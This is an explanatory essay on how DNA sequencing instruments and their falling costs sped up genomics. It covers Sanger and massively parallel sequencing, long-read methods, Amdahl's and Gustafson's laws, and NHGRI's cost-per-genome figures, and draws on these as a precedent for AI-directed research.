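# DNA sequencing and automated structural biology as precedents for scientific acceleration by instruments

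## How an instrument can speed up a science

DNA is the long chain molecule that carries hereditary information in living things. Its links come in four kinds, called bases and written A, C, G and T. A DNA sequence is the order of those letters along a stretch of the chain, and the complete human sequence, or genome, has about three billion letters. Some stretches, called genes, contain instructions for making proteins, the molecules that carry out most of a cell's functions. Each group of three letters in the instructions stands for one amino acid. The cell joins the amino acids in that order, and the finished chain folds into its own shape. A protein structure is a description of that shape, which at best gives the position of nearly every atom.

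Biologists want DNA sequences mainly to compare them, such as a tumour's with that of healthy tissue from the same patient, a sick child's with those of healthy parents, or a human's with a mouse's, because the differences point to the genes that matter. Biologists want protein structures because a protein acts on other molecules largely by fitting against them, so its shape helps to explain what it does and shows chemists where a drug might bind. A sequence gives the order of a protein's amino acids but not directly its shape, and for decades biologists could find the shape only by a separate experiment.

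DNA sequencing and structural biology both began as slow, skilled handwork, and machines took over much of it. Sequencing machines read DNA. In X-ray crystallography, a protein crystal scatters a beam of X-rays, and software calculates the positions of the atoms from the resulting pattern. In cryo-electron microscopy (cryo-EM), a microscope takes pictures of many frozen copies of a molecule, and software combines them into a three-dimensional structure. These instruments are special-purpose, and each does one kind of measurement or preparation. Some laboratories added robot arms, but an arm that moves crystals into an X-ray beam does only that.

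### Measurement, data and discovery

People who praise these machines often conflate three claims: that measurement became cheap, that data became plentiful, and that biologists discovered more. Cheap measurement means a low unit cost, the price of one standard output such as a genome or a protein structure. The amount of data depends on unit cost, funding, the supply of samples, and the machines' throughput, which is how much they complete in a given time. Discovery means learning something new about how living things work. Unit cost can fall a lot with little increase in data, and data can increase a lot with little increase in discovery.

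In the early years of genomics, sequencing was getting cheaper but still cost too much to produce plentiful data. *Technological Change Driving Scientific Questions* (Felsenfeld and Wetterstrand, 2026) describes this period. Both writers were staff of the National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI), the US agency that paid for much of the early sequencing. Between about 2002 and 2005, the International HapMap Project sampled more than 250 genomes to chart common genetic differences between people. Although the price of sequencing was already dropping, sequencing them all in full might have cost more than $2.5 billion. So the researchers sequenced selected portions, looked for the places where people differ, and then tested a larger number of people at only those places. In 2019, sequencing two thousand genomes in full for a successor project cost about $3 million.

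Cheaper data can also be worse for some purposes. The machines that brought the price down read DNA in short pieces, which makes large rearrangements of the genome hard to detect. Older and much more expensive methods could detect these in 2004, so for a while cheaper sequencing made this kind of measurement harder.

The gap between data and discovery is harder to measure. Felsenfeld and Wetterstrand use a Google Scholar search for "whole genome sequencing" as a rough measure of activity. It finds 321 new publications for 2000 and 25,400 for 2018, a rise of about eighty times, while the cost of a genome fell nearly seventy-thousandfold. Even the eightyfold rise would overstate the machines' contribution if read as a count of discoveries, since a paper may report a sequence without explaining anything. Studies of common diseases have found statistical links between more than seventy thousand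 genetic variants and human traits, but it is much harder to tell which variants cause the effect. Felsenfeld and Wetterstrand write that cheap sequencing determined which questions could be asked, "though not necessarily answered yet".

Still, the gains in measurement were enormous and came without general-purpose robots, so these fields are a natural precedent for AI-directed research, in which an AI system chooses the experiments and interprets the results. Such systems can already plan much more than they can carry out. 张 (2026) reports in *AI参与科研方式发生深刻变化* that, in a test in July 2026, the system Biomni designed a gene-editing experiment from start to finish and left only the laboratory work to people. The pace of such research depends on progress in robotics if it needs robots as versatile as a human technician, but much of the equipment already exists if it can run on machines that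 each do one job, as sequencing did. Whether AI-directed research can advance the way sequencing and structural biology did depends on how fast a measurement can improve and how much of a science improves along with it.

### Moore's law and the halving time

The usual yardstick for a falling cost is Moore's law, which comes from computing. In 1965 Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, wrote that the number of transistors on a chip was doubling roughly every year. In 1975 he revised this to every two years (November, 2018, *More than Moore's Mores*). If a chip does twice as much for the same price, each unit of computing costs half as much, so Moore's law also describes a cost that halves about every two years. NHGRI plots this rate of decline on its graphs of sequencing costs because it considers a technology that keeps up with Moore's law to be "doing exceedingly well".

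To compare other costs with this one, it helps to turn any fall into a halving time, the time in which the unit cost drops by half:

halving time = elapsed time ÷ log₂(old cost ÷ new cost)

The base-2 logarithm of the ratio of an old cost to a new one is the number of times the cost has halved. A fall from $800 to $100 is eightfold, or three halvings. If that took six years, the cost halved every two years, which is the pace of Moore's law. According to NHGRI, the cost of a human genome fell from about $95 million in September 2001 to $525 in May 2022. That is about seventeen and a half halvings in under twenty-one years, or one every fourteen months.

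A halving time is an average, so it doesn't show whether a cost fell steadily or all at once. A cost that stays flat for nine years and then falls a thousandfold in the tenth has a halving time of about one year over the decade, the same as a cost that halves every year. The difference matters to anyone planning a laboratory.

Moore's law is an imperfect yardstick for sequencing. November stresses that it held because people worked to make it hold. The semiconductor industry published roadmaps that set out what firms had to achieve and by when, so the forecast was partly a plan. The law is also not independent of sequencing, which needs a great deal of computing and gained from cheaper chips. November suspects that the comparison served a political purpose too, since boasts about outrunning computers helped keep the public patient while medical results came slowly. More recently, *Scientific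 Discovery in the Age of AI and Supercomputing* (2025) remarked that Moore's law may be stalling even as total computing power keeps growing. The law is still useful as a reference speed because it shows how fast a unit cost can fall when an industry pushes on it for decades, though it doesn't show whether buyers make good use of what they buy.

### Why a thousandfold faster machine may save only forty days

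A measurement is only one step in a study. Researchers also have to choose a question, obtain and prepare samples, and analyse and interpret the results. Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, describes how much a whole process speeds up when only some of its steps do. Amdahl (1967) argued against the hope that running many processors in parallel would make computers vastly faster. About 40 percent of the instructions a computer executed were for managing data, and these had to run in sequence. Amdahl concluded that effort spent on the parallel part was "wasted" unless the sequential part sped up by nearly as much.

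The 1967 paper has no equations, but the rule is easy to write down. If the steps of a process take times t₁, t₂ and so on, and each becomes faster by its own factor k₁, k₂ and so on, then

new total time = t₁/k₁ + t₂/k₂ + … + tₙ/kₙ

A step that nobody has improved has a factor of 1 and takes as long as before.

Suppose a study takes 100 days, 40 for measurement and 60 for everything else. A new instrument that measures 1,000 times faster cuts the 40 days to 0.04, a little under an hour. The study now takes 60.04 days, which makes it about 1.7 times as fast as before. The other work has become the bottleneck, the step that limits the speed of the whole study. An instrument a million times faster than the original would save less than one more hour, but halving the other 60 days would cut the total to about 30 days and make the study about 3.3 times as fast as it was originally.

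How much a machine speeds up a study therefore depends heavily on the share of the work it replaces. If measurement had taken 95 of the 100 days, the same instrument, measuring a thousand times faster, would have cut the study to about five days, making it nearly twenty times faster.

AI has sped up scientists' thinking rather than their measurements, and the slower stages of research seem to limit the gains here too. Hall (2026), in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, describes a survey of 637 scientists by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT. About 44 percent said that their main bottleneck had moved in the past two years towards later stages such as physical experiments and data collection, and 41 percent said that their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. The survey drew on online panels, which may over-represent keen users of AI.

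Gustafson (1988) answered Amdahl in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law* with a point that matters a lot for instruments. People who get a faster computer usually take on a bigger job rather than finish the same one sooner. Gustafson's group at Sandia National Laboratories ran three practical problems on 1,024 processors. The sequential share was between 0.4 and 0.8 percent, for which Amdahl's formula allows a speed-up of roughly 110 to 200 times. The group reported speed-ups of more than 1,000 times because it let the problem grow with the machine and compared the run time with the time one processor would have needed for the bigger version.

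The example changes in the same way if the researchers keep their 100 days and spend 40 of them measuring with the new instrument. They then collect 1,000 times as much data. Measuring that much with the old instrument would have taken 40,000 days, and the whole study about 110 years. By this measure the new instrument speeds up the work about 400 times, compared with 1.7 times in the earlier calculation.

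Which figure is more accurate depends on whether the other 60 days stay at 60 as the study grows. In Gustafson's computing problems, tasks such as loading the program took no longer for larger jobs, but many laboratory tasks do take longer. If one of the 60 days is spent handling samples one at a time, a study with a thousand times as many samples needs a thousand days for that task alone. The figure of 400 also measures the gain in the amount of data. If the researchers wanted to answer one question, and the original 40 days of measurement were enough to do so, the extra data are worth little to them and the gain is 1.7.

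### Tools or ideas

A faster instrument does not speed up the choice of what to measure, and historians of science have long disagreed about how much that choice matters. The physicist Freeman Dyson argued, in a talk excerpted in Rickard's *Tool-driven Scientific Revolutions*, that new tools drive scientific revolutions more often than new concepts do. He was attacking the influence of Thomas Kuhn, whose *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) focused on rival concepts and took quantum mechanics as its model. *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions at Fifty* (Rees, 2012) summarises Kuhn's view as being that scientists' discoveries depend largely on the questions they ask, which depend in part on their philosophical commitments. Dyson was more conciliatory in another passage, quoted in the blog post *kuhn and galison* (2019): "Both pictures are true and neither is complete."

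Two recent studies add quantitative support to the case for tools. In *Predictable serendipity*, Krauss (2026) examined more than 750 major discoveries, including all those that won Nobel prizes. About one in six reportedly involved luck, and these typically came soon after the first use of a powerful new tool, as when an improved microscope revealed cells. In *The Rising Dominance of Methods Across Science*, Krauss, Rosenfeld and Bornmann (2026) classified over three million articles by computer and found that the share whose main contribution is a method rose from about 20 percent in 1980 to 40 percent in 2019.

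The second result is about what scientists publish, and methods could be common in journals without driving discoveries. The first has a more serious weakness as a guide to what a new instrument will bring. It comes from tracing discoveries back to the tools behind them, which leaves out tools that led to little. Judging a new instrument's odds requires starting with the instruments and following what came of each.

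Felsenfeld and Wetterstrand's history of sequencing shows that the machines both helped with old questions and led to new ones. Population geneticists were asking how human groups differ long before anyone could sequence a genome cheaply, and the machines let them study those differences across the whole genome at once. Other questions, such as how many species one must compare to find every stretch of DNA that evolution has preserved, took shape only as the data came in. Sceptics had not foreseen any of this. One of the two authors remembers hearing that such projects would make young researchers "stupid", because they would collect data and never analyse it.

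## How sequencing machines came to read billions of DNA fragments at once

The four bases of DNA are too small and too alike to read by looking at the molecule, so every sequencing method converts their order into something easier to measure, such as a length, a colour or an electric current. Since the 1970s the machines have changed most in how many pieces of DNA they handle at a time, which has mattered much more than how fast they read each piece.

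### Sanger sequencing

The method used to sequence the first human genome came from Frederick Sanger's laboratory in Cambridge, England, and is based on how cells copy DNA. DNA normally has two strands, in which A pairs with T and C pairs with G, so either strand can be a template for the other. An enzyme called DNA polymerase moves along a single strand and builds the matching one base by base. It starts from a primer, a short piece of DNA that binds to a known spot on the template.

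Sanger, Nicklen and Coulson (1977), in *DNA sequencing with chain-terminating inhibitors*, used altered bases that the enzyme can attach to a growing strand but cannot build on, because they lack the chemical group to which the next base would bond. One tube held many copies of the template, the four ordinary bases and some altered T. Each new strand grew until it happened to take up an altered T, so the tube ended up with strands of many lengths, all ending in T. Three more tubes did the same for A, C and G. The researchers loaded the four mixtures into separate lanes on a slab of gel and applied a current for 14 hours. Short strands travel through a gel faster than long ones, so the strands separated by length into bands, which showed up on film because they contained a radioactive base. The researchers then read the sequence from the order of the bands and the lane each one was in.

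With one primer, researchers could usually read about the first 200 bases of a stretch, and occasionally 300. Strands several hundred bases long that differ in length by only one base travel almost together through the gel, so their bands merge. Some strands also fold back on themselves and travel at a speed that doesn't match their length. In one of the published gels, a single strong band represented four Gs in a row. Sanger and colleagues advised against relying on a single result and recommended checking it with another technique or by reading the opposite strand.

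*The sequence of sequencers* (Heather and Chain, 2016) describes two improvements that made automatic machines possible. Fluorescent dyes, with a different colour for each altered base, replaced radioactivity, so the reactions needed one tube instead of four. Very thin tubes called capillaries replaced the slab of gel. A detector records the colours as the strands pass, and software turns the coloured peaks into letters. A capillary machine can read up to 96 samples in a run, according to *Decoding the microbial universe with metagenomics*.

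A read, one continuous stretch of letters from a machine, was still less than 1,000 bases long, and the human genome has three billion. Laboratories therefore broke the DNA into overlapping pieces and inserted each piece into bacteria, which copied it as they grew. The laboratories then sequenced the pieces separately, and a computer joined them where they overlapped. The large genome centres ran this as a production line, with robots to pick bacterial colonies and pipette reagents. To monitor the work, centres reported the share of attempted reads that succeeded, counting only those with at least 100 good bases, according to *The NHGRI Genome Sequencing Cost Curve* (Wetterstrand and LoTempio, 2026).

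The robots made each step faster, but every fragment still needed its own colony, reaction and capillary run. The method scaled so badly that sequencing whole genomes required "warehouse-sized facilities" (Gresham and Kruglyak, 2008, *Rise of the Machines*). Producing the raw data for the human genome took several hundred capillary machines several years, according to *Accurate Whole Human Genome Sequencing using Reversible Terminator Chemistry* (Bentley, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2008), which presented one of the replacements for capillary sequencing.

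### Quality scores and coverage

A production line can't rely on people to inspect every trace. In the 1990s a program called Phred took over much of that judgement by attaching an estimated chance of error to each letter. Green, in *Base-Calling of Automated Sequencer Traces Using Phred. II. Error Probabilities*, expressed it as a quality score:

Q = −10 log₁₀(p)

Here p is the estimated probability that the letter is wrong. A score of 20 means one error in 100, a score of 30 means one in 1,000, and each further ten points cuts the error rate by a factor of ten. A score of 20 became the accepted standard for a good base.

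Phred derived these estimates from reads of DNA whose sequence was already known. It measured features of the trace that tend to accompany mistakes, such as unevenly spaced peaks, and recorded how often letters with each combination of features were wrong. Green wanted the scores to separate good letters from bad ones as well as being right on average. If a million letters contain 10,000 errors, a program that gives every letter a 1 percent chance of error is correct overall but doesn't help anyone decide which letters to trust. A program that identifies one half with an error rate of 0.2 percent and another half with 1.8 percent is more useful, because software can then weigh conflicting reads without human help. Scores from different makes of newer machines are less comparable than they look, because each manufacturer calculates its own.

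Accurate letters are not enough if parts of the genome go unread. Coverage is the average number of times a set of reads covers each position:

c = NL/G

If N reads of length L land at random on a genome of length G, each read covers a given position with probability L/G, so the chance that all N miss it is (1 − L/G)ᴺ. For a large genome this is very nearly e⁻ᶜ, where c = NL/G is the average number of reads covering each position. The expected fraction of the genome left unread is therefore also about e⁻ᶜ.

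For Sanger sequencing, NHGRI assumed sixfold coverage of a human genome with reads of about 500 bases. That requires 36 million reads and leaves about 0.25 percent of the genome (e⁻⁶) unread, or more than seven million bases. At 30-fold coverage, the usual figure for newer machines, the unread fraction is about 10⁻¹³, or far less than one base in the whole genome.

Laboratories pay for 30-fold coverage to correct errors as well as to close random gaps. They need several reads at each position so that the correct ones outnumber the wrong ones. A person also has two copies of most chromosomes, and software can detect a difference between them only if enough reads come from each. When Bentley and colleagues cut the coverage of a woman's X chromosomes to 15-fold, they missed one of the two letters at 1.27 percent of the tested sites where her copies differed.

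The formula also underestimates how much sequence is missed, because reads don't land entirely at random. In the same X chromosome data, the variance in the number of reads per position was more than twice what chance would produce. About half of the excess arose because the chemistry worked unevenly on stretches rich or poor in G and C. Bentley and colleagues later sequenced a whole genome at an average of about 40-fold, and roughly 0.1 percent of the standard human sequence, some three million letters, still had no reads. The formula predicts no such gaps at that depth, and more reads of the same kind would probably not have filled most of them.

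### Copying and reading fragments in place

Massively parallel sequencing removed the need to copy DNA fragments in bacteria and set up a separate reaction for each one. Margulies, Egholm and colleagues (2005) presented the first machine of this kind to become widely available, made by 454 Life Sciences, in *Genome Sequencing in Open Microfabricated High Density Picoliter Reactors*. They demonstrated it on a bacterium with a genome of 580,000 letters.

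They started with library preparation, which turns a DNA sample into fragments that a machine can use. They broke the genome at random and joined adapters, short pieces of known sequence, to the ends of the fragments. Every fragment then had the same ends, so one primer worked for all. Next they attached the fragments to beads, ideally one fragment per bead, and mixed the beads into an emulsion of water droplets in oil. Inside each droplet, polymerase copied the fragment until the bead carried about ten million copies, enough to produce a measurable signal.

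The beads went into a slide six centimetres square with 1.6 million wells. The machine washed the four bases over the slide one at a time, in a fixed order. Wherever a base matched the next position on a template, polymerase added it, and other enzymes turned a by-product of that reaction into light. A camera under the slide recorded which wells lit up. In four hours the machine produced about 306,000 good reads, averaging 110 bases each.

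Its weakness was repeated letters. If a template calls for five As in a row, all five join at once, and the machine has to infer the number from the brightness of one flash. It is hard to tell seven from eight this way. About 3.3 percent of the letters in individual reads involved a missing or extra base, and around 0.5 percent were wrong.

Solexa, which Illumina later bought, avoided the counting problem. In the method of Bentley and colleagues, the fragments stick to the surface of a flow cell, a chamber covered with short DNA strands that match the adapters. Each fragment bends over so that its free end sticks to a neighbouring strand, and polymerase copies the resulting bridge. Repeating this produces a cluster of identical copies about a thousandth of a millimetre across. The machine then adds all four types of base together, each with its own coloured dye and a chemical block that prevents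 a second base from joining. It photographs the surface, strips off the dyes and blocks, and starts the next cycle. Because each strand gains only one base per cycle, the machine reads five As in a row over five cycles and doesn't have to count them in a single step.

The drawback was short reads, only 35 bases at first. In every cycle a few strands in a cluster fall behind or run ahead, and eventually the colours blur. Better chemistry has since lengthened the reads to about 150 bases.

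Applied Biosystems' SOLiD used an enzyme that joins short labelled pieces of DNA to the strand growing along the template, instead of one that adds single bases. Heather and Chain judged it competitive in cost per base but behind Illumina in read length, which made its reads harder to assemble. NHGRI's centres stopped reporting figures for 454 and SOLiD at the start of 2013, and by 2016 Illumina had a near-monopoly.

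Ultima Genomics, which unveiled its technology in 2022, has returned to washing one type of base at a time over the DNA. It uses unblocked bases, only a fraction of which carry a dye, and this saves expensive reagents. It also replaces the flow cell with an open silicon wafer, which the semiconductor industry can supply very cheaply. Runs of the same base are again the weak point, as they were for 454's machine in 2005, but Biocompare, a trade publication, reports that Ultima's machine-learning software can count runs of up to 12.

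### One preparation for billions of reads

None of these machines is quick with a single fragment. The 454 machine needed more than two minutes per base. It was economical because hundreds of thousands of fragments shared those minutes, along with the reagents, the camera and the technician. A simplified formula shows the difference this makes:

cost per read = (shared cost of a run ÷ number of reads) + cost of handling one fragment

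In Sanger sequencing the second term was large and didn't shrink as a project grew. Engineers could only trim it. *Simple, robust methods for high-throughput nanoliter-scale DNA sequencing* (2005) describes one of the better efforts, which cut each reaction to 400 billionths of a litre and used about a tenth of the usual reagents. In the same year, 454's wells were more than 5,000 times smaller and, more importantly, nobody had to fill them one by one. With the second term close to zero, fitting twice as many fragments on a surface nearly halves the cost of a read, and the manufacturer can try to double the number again with the next model.

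Reading many fragments at once also reduced the labour needed per read. One person prepared the library for Margulies and colleagues' bacterium in four hours, and one person then spent six hours copying the fragments and loading the slide. Those ten hours of work produced 306,000 reads, or one for about every eighth of a second. A 96-capillary machine would have needed around 640 runs to collect as many bases, even with reads five times as long, and someone would have had to prepare more than 60,000 separate samples.

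The gap has grown since then. Ultima Genomics (2026) announced a wafer that yields 20 billion reads, for release in the second half of 2026, and described this as double its existing output. The existing wafer, at 10 billion, gives about 100 million times as many reads as a capillary run. A capillary machine can complete several runs in a day, but even at 20 runs a day it would need about 14,000 years to match one wafer.

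The cost per read is low only when the run is full. A biologist who wants to check one gene does not need 10 billion reads, and Sanger sequencing remains practical for such small jobs. For larger jobs, laboratories attach a different short DNA tag to each sample, pool the samples, and use software to sort the reads afterwards. Ultima also planned half and quarter wafers for customers who cannot fill a whole one. The fall in unit cost therefore favoured both studies with many samples and laboratories large enough to keep a machine in regular use.

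### What short reads lost

A 35-letter read can't always be matched to a single place in the human genome, because many stretches of the genome occur in several nearly identical copies, and a read from inside one copy fits equally well in the others. If the genome were a random sequence, almost every read would fit in only one place, since there are about 10²¹ possible sequences of that length and only three billion positions in the genome.

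Bentley and colleagues used two programs, MAQ and ELAND, to place the same X chromosome reads. MAQ assigned each ambiguous read at random to one of its possible positions, and its reads covered 99.94 percent of the chromosome. ELAND discarded every read without a unique best position, and its reads covered only 91 percent. Most of the difference was sequence that the machine had read but nobody could place with confidence.

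Large rearrangements are hard to find for a related reason. If a stretch of chromosome has been flipped, most reads from inside it look normal. Only reads that cross its edges reveal the change, and those edges often lie in repeats. Paired reads help. The machine reads both ends of a fragment of known length, and software checks how far apart the two ends fall on a standard sequence. If they fall too far apart, the person is probably missing DNA between them. If one end points the wrong way, a stretch may have been flipped. Bentley and colleagues used this method to find a flipped stretch of 369 letters between two deletions, but they had only partial evidence for other inversions and wrote that the analysis needed further work.

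All of this requires a reference genome, a finished sequence from the same species with which to compare the reads. Building a genome from reads alone requires overlaps long enough to be unambiguous, which 35-letter reads can rarely provide. With a reference, a program only has to find where each read fits best and note the differences. This is much easier, but it is still a very large task with four billion reads, as there were for the Nigerian man whose genome Bentley and colleagues sequenced.

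Early Illumina reads would have been of little use for human genetics without the human reference genome, which came from the more expensive capillary machines. Species without a reference gained less at first. Bacteria were an exception because their genomes are small and contain few repeats. Margulies and colleagues assembled a bacterial genome from 110-letter reads into 25 pieces, compared with 28 at the same stage of the original Sanger project. Sixteen of the remaining breaks were at repeats. They warned that assembling mammalian genomes might require paired reads or similar methods.

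### Reading single molecules

The length of short reads is limited largely because the copies in a cluster drift out of step. A machine that reads one molecule at a time avoids this problem, so its reads can be far longer, but it has to detect a much weaker signal.

Pacific Biosciences, or PacBio, fixes a single polymerase at the bottom of a hole narrower than the wavelength of light. Laser light reaches only the bottom of the hole, so the detector picks up the dye on the base that the polymerase is adding and almost nothing else. To improve accuracy, the machine reads a circular piece of DNA several times and combines the passes. Biocompare puts the accuracy of these combined reads at 99.9 percent per base.

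Oxford Nanopore Technologies reads DNA without polymerase or dyes, using a method explained in *Nanopore Ultra-Long Sequencing for FSHD*, a review of its use in a muscle disease. A protein with a tiny hole through it sits in a membrane, and a voltage drives a current of charged particles through the hole. A second protein feeds a strand of DNA through at a controlled speed. The bases in the narrowest part of the hole alter the current, and a neural network translates the changes into letters. The company's first device, the pocket-sized MinION of 2014, has 512 pores, and some nanopore reads exceed four million bases, according to *Why Are Long-Read Sequencing Methods Revolutionizing Microbiome Analysis?*. Newer pores and software have raised accuracy, long the method's weak point, to about 99 percent.

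A long read with some errors can be more useful than a short one with almost none. Wetterstrand and LoTempio compare an accurate 150-base read, which may be hard to place in the genome, with a less accurate 150,000-base read, which may contain enough sequence to place easily. Long reads can span a repeat and include unique sequence on both sides of it. They can also cross both edges of a rearrangement, so they reveal much of what short reads missed.

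Long reads cost more than short reads, mainly because each disposable flow cell produces less data. By Biocompare's figures, an Illumina flow cell yields up to 8 trillion bases, an Oxford Nanopore flow cell about 200 billion, and a PacBio cell about 120 billion. PacBio names the cell as its main cost and has been testing a chemistry that lets customers use each one two or three times. It expected this to bring the price of a genome to about $350, compared with $80 to $200 for short reads. With a gap that small, the choice between them can depend on the research question. Short reads suit counting known sequences, which requires many reads but little length, while long reads may justify their higher price when searching for a rearrangement in a sick child's genome.

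Roche's sequencing by expansion is an attempt to make nanopores compete on volume. *Sequencing by Expansion (SBX)* explains that neighbouring bases in ordinary DNA are too close together for a pore to distinguish easily. Roche therefore sends an expanded copy through the pore instead of the original DNA. An enzyme makes the copy from special building blocks, each containing a folded reporter that produces a distinctive electrical signal. Acid then breaks a bond designed into each block, and the copy unfolds into a much longer molecule, with the reporters far enough apart for the pore to read.

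Roche's Axelios 1 machine produces far fewer reads and somewhat less data when the fragments are longer, according to guidance from a company presentation reported in the blog post *Roche Axelios1 Run Pricing* (2026). A four-hour run should produce 40 billion reads from fragments of about 175 bases, for a total of 7 trillion bases, but only 10 billion reads from fragments of about 500 bases, for a total of 5 trillion. Increasing accuracy also reduces output. If the machine reads both strands of each fragment and keeps only the letters on which they agree, a run yields 1.8 to 2.7 trillion bases.

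These are the manufacturer's figures for a machine that, as of March 2026, Roche planned to launch that summer. *Deciphering transcriptome complexity via long‐read sequencing* likewise cautions that much of the performance data for newer long-read platforms comes from the companies and from early studies.

### What still takes hands or hours

Preparation time has fallen less than sequencing time. For Roche's more accurate two-strand method, library preparation takes about nine hours, and making the expanded molecules takes another four. The sequencing run also takes four hours, so even an instantaneous sequencer would leave about 13 hours of preparation. Roche says that standard liquid-handling robots can do the library preparation overnight, which would save labour but not time. It has also reported going from sample to a list of genetic differences in under four hours with a separate fast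 procedure, so the long preparation is partly needed for accuracy and volume.

Other companies have concentrated on removing steps. Ultima's new chemistry eliminates the emulsion and the separate machine that went with it. A laboratory can run the copying step on a liquid handler it already owns or buy a purpose-built one for $125,000. The sequencer can queue up to ten wafers, so it can run day and night with staff present for one shift.

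Illumina's TruPath Genome (Illumina, 2026) moves library preparation onto the flow cell. Long DNA molecules break up there, and pieces of the same molecule tend to settle near one another. Software can then use cluster positions to work out which short reads came from the same molecule, recovering some of the long-range information that short reads normally lose. Illumina reports about ten minutes of hands-on time and an output of 16 genomes a day.

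Someone still has to collect the blood, saliva or tumour and extract its DNA, and the machine's requirements limit which samples can be used. A read can't be longer than the molecule it comes from, so very long reads require DNA that has survived extraction in long pieces. The machine also needs enough DNA. PacBio recently cut the amount it requires by a factor of four, to 500 billionths of a gram, which made it possible to use the method on samples from newborn babies and in large studies based on saliva.

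## How the price of sequencing fell, and what the figures measure

A quoted price for a genome may cover sample preparation, machine operation and staff pay, or only some of these. The best-known figures come from NHGRI, which tracked what its grant-funded sequencing centres spent between 2001 and 2022. According to Wetterstrand and LoTempio, NHGRI staff collected the figures to manage their own programmes and did not expect the resulting graph to become famous.

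### From a million bases to a genome

The centres reported the cost of a megabase, or one million bases, of raw sequence. NHGRI worked out the cost of a genome from that:

cost per genome = cost per megabase × 3,000 × coverage

The 3,000 is the approximate size of the human genome in megabases. NHGRI changed the coverage it assumed when the machines changed. It assumed sixfold coverage for Sanger sequencing and tenfold for 454's machine, whose costs it used for only one quarter. From April 2008 it assumed 30-fold coverage because the Illumina and SOLiD machines then in use produced much shorter reads.

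| Quarter reported | Cost per megabase | Assumed coverage | Cost per genome |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2001 | $5,292.39 | 6 | $95,263,072 |
| October 2007 | $397.09 | 6 | $7,147,571 |
| January 2008 | $102.13 | 10 | $3,063,820 |
| April 2008 | $15.03 | 30 | $1,352,982 |
| October 2011 | $0.09 | 30 | $7,743 |
| July 2015 | $0.015 | 30 | $1,363 |
| May 2022 | $0.006 | 30 | $525 |

The change from sixfold to 30-fold coverage means that a genome needs five times as many bases as before, so the cost of a genome has fallen less than the cost of a base. Between October 2007 and April 2008, the cost of a megabase fell 26-fold and the cost of a genome only fivefold. Over the whole series, the cost of a megabase fell nearly 900,000-fold and the cost of a genome about 180,000-fold. The smaller number is the better measure of the fall in the price of human genomes, since a megabase of short reads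 is less useful for sequencing a genome than a megabase of long ones.

NHGRI's genome figures cover different products before and after 2008. The Human Genome Project, the international effort to sequence the first human genome, had produced a draft by 2001. Before 2008, NHGRI priced enough sequence for a draft of that quality. From 2008, it priced reads to compare with the project's finished sequence, the human reference genome. Wetterstrand and LoTempio say that the $1,000 genome is "really the $1000 alignment". The later prices are low partly because governments and charities had already paid for the reference.

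Most of the genomes in the graph were also hypothetical. In the first decade of the series, the centres spent much of their effort on other species, including the chicken, chimpanzee, honeybee and sea urchin, and human DNA did not make up most of their output until 2009. In October 2005, NHGRI put the cost of a human genome at $13.8 million, but its large centres were not sequencing any more human genomes at the time. The figure was an estimate of what one would have cost if a centre had done all the work at that quarter's average price.

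Real projects take longer than a quarter, and their costs can differ considerably from NHGRI's quarterly estimates. The sequence of the dog genome, which is similar in size to the human genome, appeared in 2005. The project cost about $30 million, more than NHGRI's estimate for a human genome at any point in 2004 or 2005. Part of the difference probably arose because the project paid for sequencing earlier, when prices were higher.

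The Human Genome Project cost $2.7 billion in 1991 dollars, but that total included mapping, technology development and the genomes of several other species. The working draft cost about $300 million, and finishing it added about $150 million. Comparing the $2.7 billion with the 2022 figure of $525 makes the fall look almost thirty times larger than it is in NHGRI's series.

### What NHGRI counted and left out

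NHGRI divided the centres' spending into production and non-production costs, and included only production costs in the graph. These covered labour, management, utilities, reagents and other supplies, the purchase price of machines spread over three years, software for sample tracking and initial data processing, submission of data to a public database, and overhead.

NHGRI left out non-production costs, which included quality control for sequencing projects, managing individual projects, computing equipment, and developing new methods and software. It also left out all analysis beyond the initial processing, which means assembling the reads or aligning them to a reference, finding where the person's sequence differs from the reference (variant calling), and working out whether any of the differences matter.

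This was a sensible way to manage a production line, because every project needed raw sequence, whatever the species, and NHGRI could compare centres and decide which studies had become affordable. However, it is a poor way to estimate a study's budget. In 2019, researchers sequenced two thousand genomes for about $3 million, or $1,500 each, while NHGRI's four estimates for that year ranged from $606 to $989 per genome.

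Wetterstrand and LoTempio write that NHGRI's first cost reports used "fully loaded" costs, which included technology and software development, and that it switched to production costs alone in the period that began in 2004. The estimated cost of a genome fell from $40.2 million in October 2003 to $20.4 million in April 2004, its fastest fall in the Sanger years. Some of that drop may have come from the new definition, though the centres were also becoming more efficient.

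### One steep fall between two slower ones

Averaged over the whole series, the cost of a genome halved every fourteen months, but it never fell at that pace for long. The last Sanger figures are from October 2007, and by October 2011 the steepest part of the fall was over. Dividing the series at those two dates gives very different halving times:

| Period | Cost per genome | Size of the fall | Halving time |
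|---|---|---|---|
| September 2001 to October 2007 | $95.3 million to $7.1 million | 13-fold | 20 months |
| October 2007 to October 2011 | $7.1 million to $7,743 | 923-fold | 5 months |
| October 2011 to May 2022 | $7,743 to $525 | 15-fold | 33 months |

In the first period the centres used capillary machines throughout, and the cost of sequencing fell slightly faster than Moore's law. Felsenfeld and Wetterstrand credit the centres' ingenuity for significant savings, through larger scale, better sample preparation and more economical use of reagents. If the accounting change explains much of the drop in early 2004, the underlying pace was slower. From April 2004 to October 2007 the cost halved every 28 months, slower than Moore's law.

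The centres then switched to massively parallel sequencing machines, which cut the cost of a genome 21-fold in the year to October 2008. This drop made the cost curve famous. At the pace of Moore's law, it would have taken about nine years.

After October 2011, the cost of sequencing fell more slowly than Moore's law would predict, and much of the drop came in a single quarter. Between April and July 2015, the cost of a genome fell from $4,211 to $1,363 as the centres began using Illumina's HiSeq X Ten. The gain came from running many machines in parallel, with largely the same chemistry as before. The halving time was about four years in the three and a half years before that quarter, and about five years in the nearly seven years after it.

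The quarterly figures are noisy, so the exact halving time depends on which quarter the last period ends in. NHGRI's estimate was $851 in February 2021 and $454 in May. The halving time is 35 months if the period ends in February and 28 months if it ends in May, and either rate of decline is slower than Moore's law.

The last two quarters also deserve some caution because NHGRI's centres sequenced so little in them. According to Wetterstrand and LoTempio's production figures, the centres produced only about two million megabases in each, enough for 23 human genomes at 30-fold coverage, compared with enough for about 18,000 in their busiest quarter, in late 2019. The slowdown doesn't depend on those two points, because ending the series in November 2021, before output fell that low, gives a halving time of 32 months.

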